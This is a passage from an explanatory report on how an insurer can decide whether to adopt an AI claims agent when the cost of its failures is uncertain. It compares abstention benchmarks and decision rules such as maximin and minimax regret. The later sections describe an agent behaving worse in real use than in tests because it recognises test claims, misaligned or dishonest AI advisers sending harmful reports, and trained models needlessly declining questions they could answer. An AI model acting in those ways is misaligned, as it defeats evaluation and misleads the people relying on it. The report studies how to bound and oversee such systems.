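| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 16 | 5 | −6 | −28 |

Claude 4.1 Opus overtakes GPT-5 at a penalty of about 0.2 and Grok 4 at about 0.4. Claude 4.5 Haiku overtakes GPT-5 at about 0.8, but both have negative scores at that penalty, so a user would do better using neither. At a penalty of 1, a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Above about 1.15, it would beat all four models in the table. These models are now old and the questions were deliberately hard, so the scores are a poor guide to claims work, but they do show that a penalty as small as about 0.2 can change the ranking.

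A single penalty for all errors treats a wrong date and a wrong drug dose alike. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer and tested 20 newer models. Half the questions had no proper answer, for example because information was missing, and models should have declined them. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on the answerable questions, 75%, but declined only 62% of the unanswerable ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62% of the answerable questions correctly and declined 92% of the unanswerable ones. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, Gemini scored highest, at 0.82, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.73.

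The result depends partly on that even split, which favours cautious models, and partly on the penalty for declining an answerable question, which Lei and colleagues set at 2 units. The ranking barely changed for penalties between 0.5 and 4, but it shifted noticeably at 8 and substantially from 16, in favour of models that attempt more questions. For an insurer with a long backlog, the appropriate penalty might be closer to the high end of this range.

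An insurer can't count on making an agent cautious by telling it what failures cost. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stated penalties of up to 100 points in the prompt, and the models still answered nearly every question. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, the researchers then replaced a model's answer with an abstention whenever its stated confidence fell below the correct threshold. All ten models lost less, but none did better than abstaining on every question. Lei and colleagues had more success with a simple hint about refusing, which raised the utility scores of all four models they tried it on. An instruction to weigh the risk of each question did better than the hint for only one model.

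In experiments with small models, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found that training with the penalty could teach a model to decline questions it was able to answer. Its average score rose towards zero in the process, which looked like improvement. If a vendor retrains the claims agent this way, the insurer should check how many claims the agent still settles.

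### Narrowing the range

If c could plausibly be above or below 124, the insurer can usually narrow the range using its existing records. The cost of correcting a failure gives a lower bound for c. If finding, correcting and explaining an average failure takes $400 of staff time, c is at least 20, even if the failure does no other harm.

Past incidents give a fuller estimate, because staff have made some of the same mistakes. If 200 recorded errors cost an average of $800 each, c is 40. Adding one case that settled for $200,000 would raise the average to about $1,800 and c to about 90, so the insurer should show the estimate with and without the most expensive cases. Records also leave out errors that nobody noticed and kinds of failure that only the agent makes.

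A legal limit on damages, or a contract in which the vendor agrees to pay, can cap the company's own loss, but neither limits the harm to the claimant. A reinsurance quote can be even more useful. If a reinsurer offers to cover all losses from the agent's failures for $12 a claim, adopting pays for the company whatever c is, because good outputs save an average of $19.84 a claim. The company would need to check the exclusions, since a policy that excluded privacy claims would not cover the failures that matter most.

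### Who gains and who bears the harm

A single range for c can hide that one group gains while another loses. Suppose $15 of the $20 is staff time saved by the company and $5 is the benefit to claimants of a faster answer. The company then breaks even if a failure costs it $1,860, and claimants as a group break even if a failure costs them $620.

If a failure costs the company $600 and the claimant $1,500, the total of $2,100 is below $2,480, so adopting passes the overall test. But without compensation, the company gains about $10 a claim while claimants lose about $7, so most of the company's gain comes at their expense. Compensation of $880 per failure would offset the claimants' average loss and still leave the company about $3 ahead on each claim.

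The insurer should therefore ask for separate ranges, and claimants or their representatives should supply the one for claimants. The insurer should collect the ranges before announcing the break-even cost of 124, because people who know it may adjust their answers towards the result they want. People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so it helps to ask what would have to happen for the cost to be twice their highest figure.

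When the managers' ranges differ, splitting the estimates by type of failure often shows where they disagree. Suppose the eight test failures were seven overpayments and one disclosed medical file, and both managers put an overpayment at 20 units. The head of operations puts the disclosure at 180, which gives an average of 40 per failure. The compliance officer puts it at 3,060, which gives an average of 400. The agent breaks even if a disclosure costs 852 units, or about $17,000. The managers can now look up what disclosures have cost similar companies. They could also ask the vendor to stop the agent from sending medical files, which would remove the only item they disagree about.

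People may find it easier to rank a long list of failure types than to price each one. Lei and colleagues used best–worst scaling, in which a judge sees four cases at a time and picks the ones where an error would do the most and the least harm. The choices from many sets of four are combined into a scale. The judges were language models, and their ranking of 1,500 cases correlated at 0.71 with that of 25 people. The insurer would still have to price a few cases in dollars, because a ranking can show that a disclosure is worse than an overpayment but not whether it is nine or 150 times worse.

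If the range still spans the break-even cost after this work, the insurer needs a decision rule that works when c is unknown.

### Harms without a common scale

Some people object to this exercise because they think certain harms can't be measured against savings. They would say that no number of promptly settled claims makes up for the agent revealing an abuse victim's address. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. One sign of this is that a manager who can't say whether savings of $2 million outweigh one such disclosure may be just as unable to say at $2.1 million. If $2 million had exactly balanced the harm, $2.1 million would have outweighed it. For this manager there may be no true value of c to find, in which case a better estimate of costs won't help.

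A common response is to set a fixed limit on harm and compare values only among the options that meet it. *Efficient Constrained Graph Search for Post-hoc Error Correction in Binary Classifiers* (2024) does this for ordinary classification errors, using a limit on acceptable degradation instead of a single error cost. Rabanser and colleagues similarly treat safety as a hard constraint.

Economists would answer that a limit on disclosures implies a price for each one. Suppose one version of the agent gains 0.90 units per claim before counting disclosures and discloses a file once in 10,000 claims. A safer version gains 0.70 units and discloses a file once in 100,000 claims. A limit of one disclosure in 50,000 claims rules out the first version. An insurer would also reject that version if it priced a disclosure at more than about 2,200 units, or $44,000. Lei and colleagues prove a similar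 equivalence in their benchmark between a fixed limit on needless refusals and a penalty for each one.

The two approaches can lead to different choices when the gains change. An insurer that prices a disclosure at $60,000 would choose the safer version today. If the savings per claim doubled, it would switch to the riskier version, because the extra $8 per claim would exceed the $5.40 in expected harm. An insurer with a fixed limit would stay with the safer version. Someone who thinks claimants have a right to privacy would prefer a limit for this reason, since on that view the company's savings should not affect how often it exposes them.

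A limit on disclosures has to be testable. Showing with 95% confidence that they happen less than once in 50,000 claims takes about 150,000 test claims with no disclosures, and no test can show that they never happen. The limit should also account for how often staff make the same mistake. If they send one file in 20,000 to the wrong person, an insurer that insists on zero would reject an AI system that meets the 1-in-50,000 limit and keep a process that exposes more people.

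## Choosing a decision rule when the failure cost stays unknown

Suppose the managers narrow c as far as they can and agree only that it lies between 10 and 200. The break-even cost of 124 falls inside that range, so they can't tell whether c is above or below it. At a failure rate of 0.8%, adopting the agent gains 0.912 units per claim if c is 10 and loses 0.608 if c is 200, while declining it yields zero whatever c is.

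One option dominates another if it does at least as well at every possible value of c and better at some. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, recommend discarding dominated options first. They argue that no method is best for choosing among the rest, and that a choice can at most be reasonable. Neither of the insurer's options dominates the other, because each is better over part of the range.

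Four classic rules work without probabilities for c. Maximin picks the option whose worst result is best. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result available for the same value of c. The Hurwicz rule ranks options by a weighted sum of their best and worst results. Equal weighting ranks options by their average result, treating all values of c as equally likely. The table shows each rule applied at the observed failure rate and at its 95% upper bound.

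| Rule | Failure rate 0.8% | Failure rate 1.44% |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Decline (adopting could lose 0.61) | Decline (adopting could lose 1.89) |
| Minimax regret | Adopt (largest regret 0.61, against 0.91 for declining) | Decline (largest regret 0.84, against 1.89 for adopting) |
| Minimax regret with splitting | Adopt for 60% of claims | Adopt for 31% of claims |
| Hurwicz | Adopt if the weight on the worst case is below 0.60 | Adopt if the weight is below 0.31 |
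| Equal weighting | Adopt (+0.15) | Decline (−0.53) |
| Equal weighting, logarithmic scale | Adopt (+0.48) | Adopt (+0.07) |

Minimax regret and equal weighting agree in both columns because the value per claim is a straight line in c, which reduces both rules, and the Hurwicz rule with a weight of 0.5, to the same test. Their agreement is therefore not independent support for either answer. Under all three rules, the insurer adopts if the midpoint of the range, 105, is below the break-even cost, which is 124 at the observed failure rate of 0.8% and about 69 at the upper bound. If the managers had settled on a range of 10 to 250, the midpoint would be 130 and all three rules would favour declining even at 0.8%.

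### Maximin

The statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of statistical decisions around worst cases in the 1940s. If V(a, c) is the value of option a when the failure cost is c, the rule is:

choose a to maximise [minimum over c of V(a, c)]

Maximin guarantees a minimum result without requiring any probability estimates. The philosopher John Rawls, who used it to argue for principles of justice, thought it suited only special situations. It works best when nobody has reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options could have outcomes the chooser could hardly accept. The insurer has no reliable probabilities for c, but it cares about gaining $18 a claim and could survive losing $12.

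Critics object that maximin judges each option only by its worst state. Even if adopting gained 900 units per claim at a c of 10, the insurer would have to decline because of the possible loss of 0.608. The economist John Harsanyi gave the example of someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and a good one in Chicago. Getting to Chicago means flying, and the plane might crash, so maximin favours the dull job.

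Defenders reply that people know roughly how rarely planes crash, and that maximin is meant for cases where they have no such figure. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts this reply but warns that a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability may, if it follows maximin, spend everything on preventing the first few and have nothing left for lesser disasters that are almost certain to happen. He would use maximin when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and avoiding it means giving up little. The claims agent doesn't meet these conditions, since declining it gives up as much as 0.912 units to avoid a loss of 0.608. If c could be as high as 20,000, adopting the agent could lose 159 units per claim, and declining would be much easier to defend.

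Maximin can also make testing pointless. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2025) studies choices between a new policy and the status quo when even unlimited data might not reveal which is better. It proves that, under a mild condition, keeping the status quo whatever the data show is a maximin choice. A bad agent will sometimes test well by luck, so adopting after good results has a negative expected value in the states where the agent is bad, while never adopting yields zero in every state. An insurer that applied maximin to every conceivable failure rate would therefore have no reason to run its test. It can avoid this by using the test to rule out implausible failure rates before it looks for the worst case.

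### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 as a less pessimistic alternative:

choose a to minimise [maximum over c of (best value available at c − V(a, c))]

If the insurer adopts and c turns out to be 200, its regret is 0.608. If it declines and c turns out to be 10, its regret is 0.912, so the rule favours adopting. The insurer can reduce its largest regret further by adopting for only a share s of its claims. The two regrets are then 0.608s and 0.912(1 − s), which are equal when s is 0.6, and the largest regret falls to 0.36. Splitting doesn't change the maximin choice, because any share above zero could lose money.

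Minimax regret counts a missed benefit as a loss, so it gives people a reason to use evidence, even evidence of doubtful quality. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) analyses a case like that of a buyer who thinks an agent is as likely to be good as bad, and then reads a favourable report whose accuracy could be anything from a coin toss to perfect. The buyer's confidence that the agent is good should stay at 50% if the report is no better than a coin toss, and rise to 100% if it is perfect. Minimax regret sets it at 75%, which limits the error either way, while under maximin the buyer would ignore the report. The disadvantage of minimax regret is that, as reports accumulate, this buyer's error shrinks much more slowly than that of someone who knows how accurate the reports are.

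A serious problem with minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose a firm offers to double-check everything the insurer's staff do. The service would lose the insurer 5 units per claim if failures are cheap and gain it 1 unit per claim if they are expensive.

| Option | Value at c = 10 | Value at c = 200 | Largest regret without the service | Largest regret with the service |
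|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | +0.912 | −0.608 | 0.608 | 1.608 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0.912 | 1.000 |
| Review service | −5 | +1 | | 5.912 |

With the service on the list, the best available result when c is 200 is a gain of 1, so the regret from adopting rises to 1.608, while the regret from declining rises only to 1. The insurer should now decline the agent, even though it does not intend to buy the service and nothing about the agent has changed.

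Savage's defenders can reply that regret measures what a choice gives up, and a new option changes that. This is a good reply when the new option is a serious contender, but the review service has by far the largest regret of the three. The insurer can protect itself by fixing the list of options in advance and leaving out any that nobody would choose. It would have to decide which to leave out without using the rule, and a manager who wanted a particular answer could try to influence the list.

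Minimax regret may also fail to give a single answer. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when the data leave enough uncertainty, infinitely many decision rules minimise the largest possible regret, and all of them sometimes split people between options or choose at random. In one example, a country has evidence about a policy only from other countries. If the estimate from the most similar country is just high enough to imply that the policy would do no harm at home, then with the figures they use, one optimal rule applies the policy to everyone and another to about 90% of people. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest using the optimal rule that splits least often, because policymakers may find splitting difficult.

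### The Hurwicz rule

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that a decision-maker could choose a degree of pessimism, w, between 0 and 1:

score of a = (1 − w) × best V(a, c) + w × worst V(a, c)

When w is 1, this rule is maximin. The claims agent's score is 0.912 − 1.52w, which is positive when w is below 0.6.

The rule suits people who want to be cautious but find maximin extreme. But no evidence can show what w should be, and the score depends only on the best and worst results. Suppose one contract gains 0.912 units at almost every value of c and loses 0.608 only at 200, while another gains 0.912 only at 10 and loses 0.608 at every other value. They have the same score, although the first is plainly better.

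This second problem doesn't arise when the insurer compares adopting with declining, because the value changes steadily between the extremes. The managers may not need to agree on w. If the head of operations would set w at 0.2 and the compliance officer at 0.5, both should adopt at a failure rate of 0.8%, but at 1.44% they would disagree about whether to adopt.

### Equal weighting

Equal weighting goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who treated cases as equally likely when there was no reason to favour any of them. For m states, the rule is:

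choose a to maximise (1/m) × Σ V(a, cⱼ)

For a continuous range, the sum becomes an average over the range. The average c is then 105, and adopting gains 0.15 units per claim. This approach has the advantage of consistency, because the insurer is calculating an ordinary expected value.

The result depends on the scale on which the insurer spreads the weight evenly. On an ordinary scale, costs between 100 and 200 get 53% of the weight. On a logarithmic scale, which gives each doubling the same weight, they get 23%, and the average c falls to 63. The insurer could also spread the weight evenly over 1/c, which is the gain from a good output divided by the cost of a failure. The average c is then about 32. At a failure rate of 1.44%, the ordinary scale leads to declining and the other two lead to adopting.

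The logarithmic scale is arguably the most natural one for a ratio like c. It gives the same answer whether the ratio is written as c or 1/c, and it suits people who are unsure whether a failure costs tens or hundreds of units. But someone who chooses it for that reason already has a view about which costs are more likely, and equal weighting was supposed to make such a view unnecessary.

### Milnor's axioms

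In 1954 the mathematician John Milnor listed properties that a good decision rule should have, checked the four rules against them, and found that none has them all.

| Property | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new option leaves the ranking of the others unchanged | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adding the same amount to every option in one state leaves the ranking unchanged | No | Yes | No | Yes |
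| Listing a state twice leaves the ranking unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The review service example shows that minimax regret lacks the property about new options. To see the problem with maximin, suppose that failures cost little only if courts become lenient, and that competitors would then cut their prices, so that the insurer loses 1 unit per claim whether or not it adopts the agent. Adopting would then yield −0.088 if c is 10 and −0.608 if c is 200, while declining would yield −1 and 0. The worst result from declining is now worse than the worst from adopting, so maximin switches to adopting, even though the price cut affects both options equally and should be irrelevant.

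Under equal weighting, splitting one scenario into two can reverse the decision, even when the value of c in that scenario stays the same. If the managers list two scenarios, with c at 10 and at 200, adopting gains 0.15 units on average. If they then split the second scenario into "court award" and "regulator's fine", each with c at 200, adopting loses 0.10 units on average.

The Hurwicz rule can score a hedge below both of the options it combines. Suppose one agent gains 1 unit only if the failure cost is low, and another gains 1 unit only if it is high. With a weight w of 0.3 on the worst case, each agent scores 0.7. Giving half the claims to each agent guarantees 0.5 units and so scores 0.5.

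No rule can avoid all these problems, because some of the properties conflict. Suppose a rule ranks all the options, prefers an option that is better in every state, and doesn't depend on how the states are labelled. It must then rank a gain of 1 unit in the state where failure does little harm equal to a gain of 1 unit in the state where failure does great harm. If new options and amounts common to every option don't affect the ranking, the two gains stay tied whatever other options are listed and whatever else both options earn. Moving a unit of value from one state to another therefore never changes an option's rank, and only the total across states matters. The rule thus weights all states equally, so its ranking can change when someone lists a state twice.

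The insurer has to decide which property to give up. Its list of options is short and under its own control, but it has no natural way to count the possible values of c. This is a modest reason to prefer minimax regret to equal weighting.

### Partial agreement about probabilities

People who can't agree on probabilities for c may still agree on limits to them. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed a rule for this situation in 1989, called maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker considers a set of priors, each a probability distribution over c, and judges each option by its expected value under the least favourable one:

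choose a to maximise [minimum over priors in the set of the expected value of V(a, c)]

Suppose the managers agree that the chance of c exceeding 100 is at most 20%. The least favourable prior puts 80% of the probability on 100 and 20% on 200, for an average of 120. At that average, adopting still gains 0.03 units per claim, so the rule favours adopting. If the limit were 30%, the average would be 130 and the rule would favour declining.

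The rule is the same as maximin if the set contains every possible prior, and the same as expected value if it contains only one. Critics object that the decision then depends on which priors the set includes, which is also a judgement. But that judgement may be easier to discuss, because the managers need only ask whether the chance that c exceeds 100 could be more than 24%, the limit at which the decision changes.

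### Info-gap analysis and robust satisficing

Some methods look for an acceptable result instead of the best one. Info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong it can be before the result becomes unacceptable:

robustness of a = largest h for which V(a, c) ≥ r whenever c is within h of the estimate

Here r is the lowest acceptable value. Suppose the insurer estimates c at 40 and needs at least 0.2 units per claim to cover the cost of the project. Adopting meets this requirement until c reaches 99, so its robustness is 59. Declining never meets it. If the insurer only needs to avoid a loss, adopting has a robustness of 84, but declining meets the requirement whatever c is. The recommendation therefore depends on whether the insurer requires a small gain or no loss.

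The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich objects that the method searches only near its first estimate, which may be badly wrong under severe uncertainty. If the true c is 400, managers get no warning from a robustness of 59 around an estimate of 40. Sniedovich also showed that info-gap analysis is mathematically a form of maximin, although Ben-Haim disputes that description. Supporters of info-gap reply that people have to start from the best estimate they have, and that the method doesn't require them to set an outer limit on c. Their reply is reasonable when the estimate has some basis, such as records of 200 past errors, but if the managers' estimates are 40 and 400, the result depends largely on which one they start from.

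Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, covers a much wider range. Analysts run each option through hundreds or thousands of scenarios and look for an option that does acceptably well in most of them, which is called robust satisficing. At a failure rate of 0.8%, adopting at least breaks even over 60% of the range of c on a linear scale and 84% on a logarithmic one. Counting scenarios this way implicitly weights them equally, so the result again depends on the choice of scale.

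Supporters can answer that the count matters less than the next step, in which analysts study the scenarios where an option fails and design a better one. Adopting fails when c is above 124, so the insurer should look for an option that works there. The cautious version of the agent, which refers 10% of claims to staff and fails on 0.2%, gains 0.88 units at a c of 10 and 0.50 at a c of 200. Maximin, minimax regret and equal weighting all favour it over the original agent and declining, as does the Hurwicz rule unless w is below 0.03. Adding this option removes almost all the disagreement between the rules, but some returns if the cautious version's true failure rate is 0.63%, the upper bound from a test with two failures in 1,000. It would then lose 0.37 units at a c of 200, and maximin would again favour declining.

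### Changing a pre-trial risk score safely

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, applied maximin to a scoring system that helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide whether to release people before trial. One part of the system flags arrestees who may commit a violent crime if released. It gives each arrestee points for risk factors such as past violent convictions, and flags anyone with at least 4 points. The researchers wanted to know whether a different threshold would be better.

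The system never flags people with fewer than 4 points and always flags the rest, so there are no data on what would happen under another threshold. Ben-Michael and colleagues had 1,891 cases from an experiment that randomly varied whether a judge saw the system's output. They assumed that the effect of showing it changes only gradually from one score to the next, and used that assumption to calculate the range of effects consistent with the data at 80% confidence. They then chose the threshold with the best worst-case improvement over the existing one. If every change could make things worse, the method keeps the existing threshold, which is why they call it safe.

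They tried ratios from 1 to 20 for the cost of a violent crime relative to that of a flag, which may lead to needless detention. Up to a ratio of 7, the data supported raising the threshold to 6 points even in the worst case, a change that would remove 95% of the flags. At higher ratios, the result depended on how gradually they assumed the effects to change. Under one assumption, the method returned to the existing threshold once the ratio reached 13.

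Ben-Michael and colleagues cite a survey that can be compared with this range. Half the respondents rated being assaulted as equivalent to between five days and six months in detention. By those ratings, an assault is between one-sixth and six times as bad as a month in detention. Those ratios favour the change, but a flag is less harmful than a month in detention, so the relevant ratios may be higher.

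The method is safe only if the assumption about gradual effects is correct, and only by the values of whoever sets the ratio. A victim and an arrestee might choose very different ratios. For most other parts of the scoring system, the researchers found too little information to support a change. They attribute this partly to maximin's strong bias towards the status quo and warn that their finding doesn't show the status quo is desirable.

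An insurer could divide the problem as they did. They applied the worst-case rule only to facts that the data left open, and showed how the answer changed with the cost ratio. A policymaker could then see which cost ratios supported the change without having to accept a particular one.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science have a related debate about inductive risk, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Many argue that scientists must consider the consequences of each error when deciding how much evidence to require. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, agrees that consequences matter but denies that a decision-maker has to accept any hypothesis. The insurer can choose an action that does reasonably well across the whole range of c without accepting that c is 40 or that it is 200.

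Manski proposes regret as the measure of inductive risk, because it multiplies the probability of a mistake by the loss the mistake causes. If c is 100, an insurer that decides by the mean has an expected regret of about 0.05 units per claim when the agent's failure rate is 1.2%. An insurer that requires a favourable 95% bound has an expected regret of about 0.28 when the rate is 0.5%, because it often refuses a good agent.

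On this view, society supplies the values and researchers supply the list of possible states. The failure cost doesn't clearly belong to either group, because it mixes facts with values. If the managers disagree only about facts, such as court awards, they can measure regret in units of the $20 saving, which is worth the same to both of them.

If people disagree about values, the choice of unit can change which option minimax regret favours. They could equally use the harm from one failure as the fixed unit and let the value of the savings vary. At a failure rate of 1.44%, the largest regret is then 0.084 units from declining and 0.009 from adopting, so the rule favours adopting. It favoured declining when regret was measured in savings. The rule gives no basis for choosing between the units, so it can't fully resolve a disagreement about values.

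Manski also accepts that these methods cover only the listed states, not possibilities that nobody has thought of. Even for the listed states, they can show that a choice is reasonable but not that it is optimal.

### Being cautious about p and c at the same time

The expected loss from failures is p × c, so safety margins on the two quantities multiply. Using the 95% upper bound raises p by a factor of 1.8, from 0.8% to 1.44%. Using the top of the range for c instead of the midpoint raises it by a factor of 1.9. Together they raise the expected loss by a factor of 3.4, from 0.84 units per claim to 2.88. If someone also assumes that graders missed one failure in five, the factor is 4.3. People may each add a margin that seems modest to them without anyone deciding that the combined factor should be more than four.

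The combination is also much less likely than either part alone. If p had a 5% chance of being above its bound, c had a 5% chance of being above 200, and the two were independent, the chance of both would be one in 400. Using the 95% bound also weights the two possible errors unequally before anyone has chosen a rule for c. Under Tetenov's criterion, which compares the largest regret from each error rather than the 95% and 5% probabilities, using the bound means counting one unit lost by wrongful adoption as heavily as about 102 units forgone by wrongful refusal.

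Ben-Michael and colleagues found a similar effect when they let the points for each risk factor change. Raising the confidence level or the cost of violence moved the result towards the existing system. At a confidence level of 80%, they could justify no changes to that system once the cost of a violent crime was set at 14 times the cost of a flag. At lower confidence levels, they could justify larger changes for the same cost of violence.

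The insurer can avoid stacking its margins by being cautious only about c and using the average of the plausible failure rates for p. The average is suitable because the insurer has good evidence about p and the value per claim is linear in p. The Bayesian calculation from the test puts this average at about 0.9%. Adopting then gains 0.90 units at a c of 10 and loses 0.81 at a c of 200. Minimax regret still favours adopting, or adopting for 53% of claims if the insurer can split them, and equal weighting gives a gain of 0.05.

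Two margins are appropriate if p and c are likely to be high together. For example, someone might find a wording that makes the agent send out other people's medical files. This would raise both the number of failures and their average cost, because disclosures cost far more than overpayments.

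## When the system may behave worse in use than in tests

The claims agent can do worse in use than in tests simply because of hurried wording or a faulty connection. Testing becomes far less informative if the agent's behaviour depends on whether a claim looks like part of a test. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training may have rewarded careful work mainly in situations that resemble tests, and test claims often have recognisable features, such as invented names or a payment system that never sends money.

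### What the test results bound

Suppose the agent fails at one rate on claims that look like tests and at another on claims that look real, and a share d of the insurer's test claims look like tests. The test then measures a mixture:

failure rate in the test = d × (rate on test-like claims) + (1 − d) × (rate on real-looking claims)

If d is 1, the rate on real-looking claims drops out of the equation, so testing any number of further claims would not reveal it. The 95% upper bound of 1.44% then applies only to the agent's behaviour under test.

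If d is 0.9, all eight failures could have come from the 100 claims that looked real. The failure rate on those claims would then be 8%, and the break-even cost would fall from 124 to about 12. At the upper bound, the rate would be 14.4% and the break-even cost about 6. The insurer can calculate these figures only if it knows that at least a tenth of its test claims passed as real, which it can't learn by counting failures. A few hundred realistic claims would therefore help more than 10,000 artificial ones. Replaying last month's claims would make the test more realistic, although a simulated payment system may still reveal that it is a test.

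### Limiting a system whose aims are unknown

An insurer that can't measure the agent's behaviour in use can still limit the harm it could do. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) analyses such limits for a hospital that lets an AI system choose which patients to treat. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and withholding treatment is worth 0. The hospital knows what share of each group, such as an age group, would benefit. The system could choose patients better by using scans or genetic markers, but it may be misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with the hospital's. In the model, a misaligned system does as much harm as it can.

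The hospital fixes the share of each group that the system must treat, and can check this by counting. It also restricts the system's inputs so that the success rate stays within chosen bounds in any subgroup the system can distinguish.

The hospital doesn't know how the extra information relates to benefit, so it considers every relationship that fits the size of each group, the share of each group that benefits, and the bounds on the inputs. Fudenberg and Liang call these relationships the ambiguity set. The system is aligned in the best case, where the most favourable relationship in the set is true, and misaligned in the worst case, where the least favourable one is true. Each design gives a pair of payoffs, one for each case. A pair is on the frontier if no other design offers a better best case without a worse worst case.

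Suppose 40% of patients in a group would benefit from treatment, the system's inputs are unrestricted, and the treatment rate is 40%. An aligned system treats exactly the patients who would benefit and gains 0.4 units per person in the group. A misaligned system fills the same quota from the 60% who would not benefit and loses 0.4. If the hospital does not rely on the system, it treats no one and gets 0, because treating everyone would lose 0.2.

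Fudenberg and Liang rank designs by the Hurwicz rule. With a weight of w on the worst case and 1 − w on the best, relying on the system is worth:

0.4 × (1 − w) − 0.4 × w = 0.4 − 0.8w

This is positive when w is below 0.5. Cutting the treatment rate to 20% halves both the possible gain and the possible loss, so the frontier is a straight line on which each extra unit of gain in the best case comes with an extra unit of loss in the worst case. Limiting the treatment rate therefore reduces the hospital's exposure but does not improve the ratio of possible gain to possible loss.

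Restricting a system's inputs can limit the harm it does if it is misaligned. Suppose the information it receives identifies 20% of the group, all of whom benefit from treatment, but doesn't distinguish between the other 80%, of whom a quarter benefit. The hospital sets the treatment rate at 20%. An aligned system then gains 0.2. A misaligned system chooses from the other 80%, but it can't tell which of them will benefit, so a quarter of the patients it treats still do and it loses only 0.1. Relying on the system is now worthwhile if w, the probability that it is misaligned, is below two-thirds.

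The best restrictions on inputs are lopsided. If most of a group wouldn't benefit, the inputs should be free to identify clear beneficiaries, but the hospital may need to limit what they reveal about who would be harmed. If most of the group would benefit, the advice reverses. This is hard to do in practice because the hospital has to know how informative its data could be without knowing how the data relate to benefit. Fudenberg and Liang let the hospital choose any bounds it likes and leave deriving them from real data to later work.

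### Which groups to delegate first

As the hospital becomes more willing to accept a bad worst case, it should delegate groups in order of how close their success rate is to 50%. Fudenberg and Liang illustrate this with three age groups. Their formula for the cutoff, 1/(1 + 2 × distance from one half), gives these results:

| Age group | Share who benefit | Distance from 50% | Rely on the system if w is below |
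|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 6 points | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 70% | 20 points | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 40 points | 0.56 |

A hospital with a w of 0.8 would delegate only the youngest group, and one with a w of 0.6 would also delegate the middle group. They would treat the groups differently because input restrictions protect some groups better than others. In the youngest group, the hospital can restrict the inputs so that the success rate would be close to 44% even if a hostile system chose the patients. In the oldest group, no restriction can guarantee a success rate above the average of 10%.

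When a wrong treatment does more harm than a right one does good, the dividing line rises from 50% to the treatment threshold described earlier, which is 99.0% for the insurer when c is 100. Fudenberg and Liang extend their ordering to this case, but they leave out groups whose success rate lies between 50% and the new line. Many of the insurer's types of claim could fall in that range, so the insurer can't simply apply the medical ordering.

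In the earlier version of the model, which Fudenberg and Liang (2025) published under the same title, the hospital did not fix a treatment rate. The system reported how the extra information related to benefit, and the hospital treated everyone whose reported chance of benefiting was at least one half. The report only had to match the known averages. If 40% of a group would benefit, a misaligned system could report that two-thirds of a particular 60% would benefit and that nobody else would, since this also averages to 40%. The hospital would then treat that 60%, and if none of them actually benefited, it would lose 0.6 units per person.

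Fixing the treatment rate at 40% reduces that loss to 0.4 and leaves the best case unchanged. In the 2026 version, Fudenberg and Liang show that the hospital never does worse with fixed rates, because a misaligned system can then choose which patients to treat but not how many. In 2025 they mainly advised giving the system attributes that identify rare segments with a high need for treatment, since false information about a segment with 1% of patients can harm at most 1% of patients.

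### Advice from a possibly dishonest system

*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies a person who makes the final decision after receiving a report from an adviser, such as an AI system. With a known probability, the adviser reports its beliefs truthfully. Otherwise, it sends whatever report would do the most harm.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that the person's best protection is a trust region, a set of reports to take at face value. When a report falls outside the region, the person acts as if the adviser had reported the nearest point on its edge. Distance here is the loss from acting on one belief when another is correct, known as a Bregman distance. This clipping limits how far any single report can move the decision.

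For a question with a yes or no answer, the trust region is a range of probabilities around the person's initial estimate. Suppose the person starts at 50%, an honest adviser's reports are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the penalty is the square of the error. The equations of Dworczak and Smolin then give these ranges:

| Probability that the adviser is honest | Reports to take at face value |
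|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Even if the adviser is 99% likely to be honest, the person should treat a reported probability of 99.9% as 92%. Honest reports that extreme are rare, and a hostile adviser would send them often if such reports had more influence. Dworczak and Smolin give the example of a radiology system that reports that cancer is nearly certain. The hospital would treat the report as strong evidence but would want another test before acting as if the diagnosis were certain.

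With two possible answers, advice helps only if the adviser is more than 50% likely to be honest. With more possibilities, the threshold can be lower, because a liar has to spread its lies widely to cancel out the honest reports. Suppose one of ten clerks made an error, each is equally likely to have made it, and the adviser knows who did. If the adviser is honest 20% of the time, the clerk it names is responsible at least 20% of the time on average, compared with 10% for a random guess. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the threshold is always between one in N and one half, where N is the number of possibilities.

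The rule becomes all or nothing when the person has only two actions and no private information. G is the expected gain from the cases where the action is worthwhile, and L is the expected loss from the cases where it isn't. Apart from exact ties, the person should follow all of the advice if the probability of honesty exceeds this threshold and otherwise none of it:

threshold = larger of L and G / (L + G)

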